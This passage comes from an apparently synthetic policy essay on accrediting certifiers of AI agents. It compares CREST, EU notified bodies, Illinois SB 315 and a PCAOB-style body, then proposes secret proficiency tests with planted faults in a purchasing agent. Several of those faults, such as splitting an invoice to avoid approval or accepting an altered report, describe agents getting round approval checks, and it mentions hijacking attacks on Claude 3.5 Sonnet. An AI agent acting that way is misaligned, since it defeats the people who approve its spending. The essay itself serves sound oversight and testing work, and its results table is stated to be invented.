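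CREST accredited ten companies under this module between its launch on 28 July and 3 September, according to Poireault (2026) in *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*. It could presumably add a module on attacking agents at a similar pace. However, moving this fast could discourage strict assessment. CREST's chief executive wanted the first accreditations to follow soon after the launch, and if half the applicants failed, it would take longer to accredit as many companies.

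An association of testers also depends on fees from the companies it judges, and the member with the best testers may pay it the most. CREST could reduce that problem by having outsiders mark a practical exam without knowing which company took it. CREST would still be a poor choice as sole accreditor, because a certifier must do more than find faults: it must also decide what they mean, refuse certificates and stay independent of its clients.

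### Governments and the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has the strongest legal model. Each member state appoints an authority that assesses certifiers, designates qualified ones as "notified bodies" and monitors them. A notified body must not help to develop the systems it assesses or advise their developers. Its certificates are valid throughout the EU. The authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation. Member states may let their national accreditation body carry out the assessments, so designation and accreditation can share staff.

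The main problem is the Act's scope. It requires outside assessment only for some high-risk systems, and developers may assess themselves for most of the high-risk uses it lists. An agent that buys pump seals is unlikely to count as high-risk. Its supplier therefore has no legal need for a notified body, and the authorities have no mandate to approve certifiers of such agents. European lawmakers could extend the system to cover these agents, or a voluntary programme could accept only certifiers that are already notified bodies. The second route would be quicker, but notified-body status would be better evidence of a certifier's independence than of its skill, since a body designated to assess face-recognition systems may know little about prompt injection.

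Illinois has taken a different approach with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The provider of Model M might need such an audit, but the supplier that builds a purchasing system on the model would not. An auditor could also be fully independent of a developer and still lack the skill to test an agent by attacking it. Approval to audit under SB 315 should therefore not count as evidence that a firm can certify agents.

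Some of the best technical knowledge is in government institutes that do not approve certifiers. CAISI's testers and their British colleagues developed the new attacks that often hijacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An accreditor could ask such an institute to write its practical exams, but still decide itself which certifiers to accredit. The institutes would have to agree to commit scarce staff time, which they might prefer to use for studying models.

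### A new dedicated body

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) recommends formal evaluation, and possibly accreditation, of algorithm auditors. A new body could do this for the certifiers of AI agents, and it would have no existing business to protect.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US created in 2002 after accounting scandals, is a possible model. It registers the firms that audit listed companies, inspects their work and can bar them from such audits. Listed companies and securities brokers fund it through a levy, so an audit firm cannot threaten to take its fees elsewhere. A marketplace or a group of large buyers could collect a similar levy from agent suppliers.

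The market may still be too small to support a new accreditation body. Sensiba and BSI together name seven firms that audit against AIUC-1, including themselves. If the body cost a hypothetical $3 million a year, that would be more than $400,000 per firm. It would also need years to build a reputation, and it might need a law before it could punish anyone. But it could start as a small technical committee that writes practical exams for existing accreditors, and grow into a full accreditor if agents become as common as their sellers expect.

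This suggests dividing the work between two bodies. National accreditation bodies should decide which certifiers to approve, because they already have the procedures, the power to withdraw approval, and recognition abroad. An independent technical committee should test whether those certifiers can find faults. Its members should come from government institutes and testers' associations, with none from the certifiers being examined. AIUC would continue to write AIUC-1 and could still run tests, but it would have to pass the same exam as other certifiers.

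### Sending several certifiers the same faulty agent

Laboratories already take exams of this kind. An organiser sends identical samples of water to many laboratories and compares the lead levels they report. For agents, the committee could take a copy of the purchasing system, plant faults in it and send it to several certifiers. Here are four faults it might use:

- Refunds skip the check against the approved list.
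- A request for approval goes through if nobody answers within two hours.
- The coordinating agent splits a large invoice into two that need no approval.
- The payment agent accepts a report that someone has altered after the research agent wrote it.

Before sending out the system, the committee has to show that each fault can cause harm, or the certifiers could fairly dispute the result. The committee also includes some features that look suspicious but are safe, so that a certifier can't do well by reporting everything. All certifiers get the same access and 40 working days.

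The results in this table are invented. The committee planted 24 faults, eight of each kind. A false alarm is a reported fault that the committee could not reproduce.

| Certifier | Visible in settings or documents | Found by attacking one agent | Only in the interaction of agents | Total | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 20 of 24 | 1 |
| B | 8 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 11 of 24 | 0 |
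| C | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 15 of 24 | 9 |
| D | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 14 of 24 | 2 |

Certifier B reads documents perfectly and would probably do well in an assessment of its procedures, but it missed every fault in the interaction between agents. An accreditor could approve it to audit documents and settings, but require it to hire a laboratory for the attacks. Certifier C found one more fault than D but raised nine false alarms, each of which could give a supplier days of needless work. The accreditor shouldn't rank C above D, since a difference of one fault may easily be luck.

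A pass mark is more reliable when the test contains more faults. Suppose a good certifier finds 80% of faults between agents on average and a poor one finds 40%. With eight faults and a pass mark of six, the good certifier would fail 20% of the time and the poor one would pass 5% of the time. With 24 faults and a pass mark of 15, those error rates drop to about 1% and 2%. These figures assume that all faults are equally hard to find and that finding one doesn't help with the next, so real error rates would be somewhat higher.

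The certifiers will also find some real faults that nobody planted, and the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many remain. If A finds 12 of these faults and D finds nine, with six in common, they have found 15 between them. D found half of the faults that A found. If D also found half of all the faults, there are about 18 in total (12 × 9 ÷ 6), and both certifiers missed about three. The true number is probably higher, because certifiers tend to find the same easy faults. The supplier gets a free list of faults to repair, which gives it a reason to lend its system for the exam.

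Some of the tests should be secret, because a certifier that knows about the exam can send its best people, and the result doesn't show how it would treat a paying client who wants to pass. The committee could set up a small company, as GAO did to test ENERGY STAR, and have it apply for a certificate with a faulty agent. The company would refuse to fix one serious fault and hint that another certifier would be less strict. If the certifier found the fault but issued the certificate anyway, the accreditor should suspend it instead of sending its staff for more training, because it would have shown that it lacks independence, not skill.

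Certifiers talk to each other, so the committee needs new faults for every round. It should publish the old faults and each certifier's results once suppliers have repaired any real systems with the same weakness. The pump company could then look up whether the firm that issued a certificate usually finds the kind of fault that cost it $4,800.
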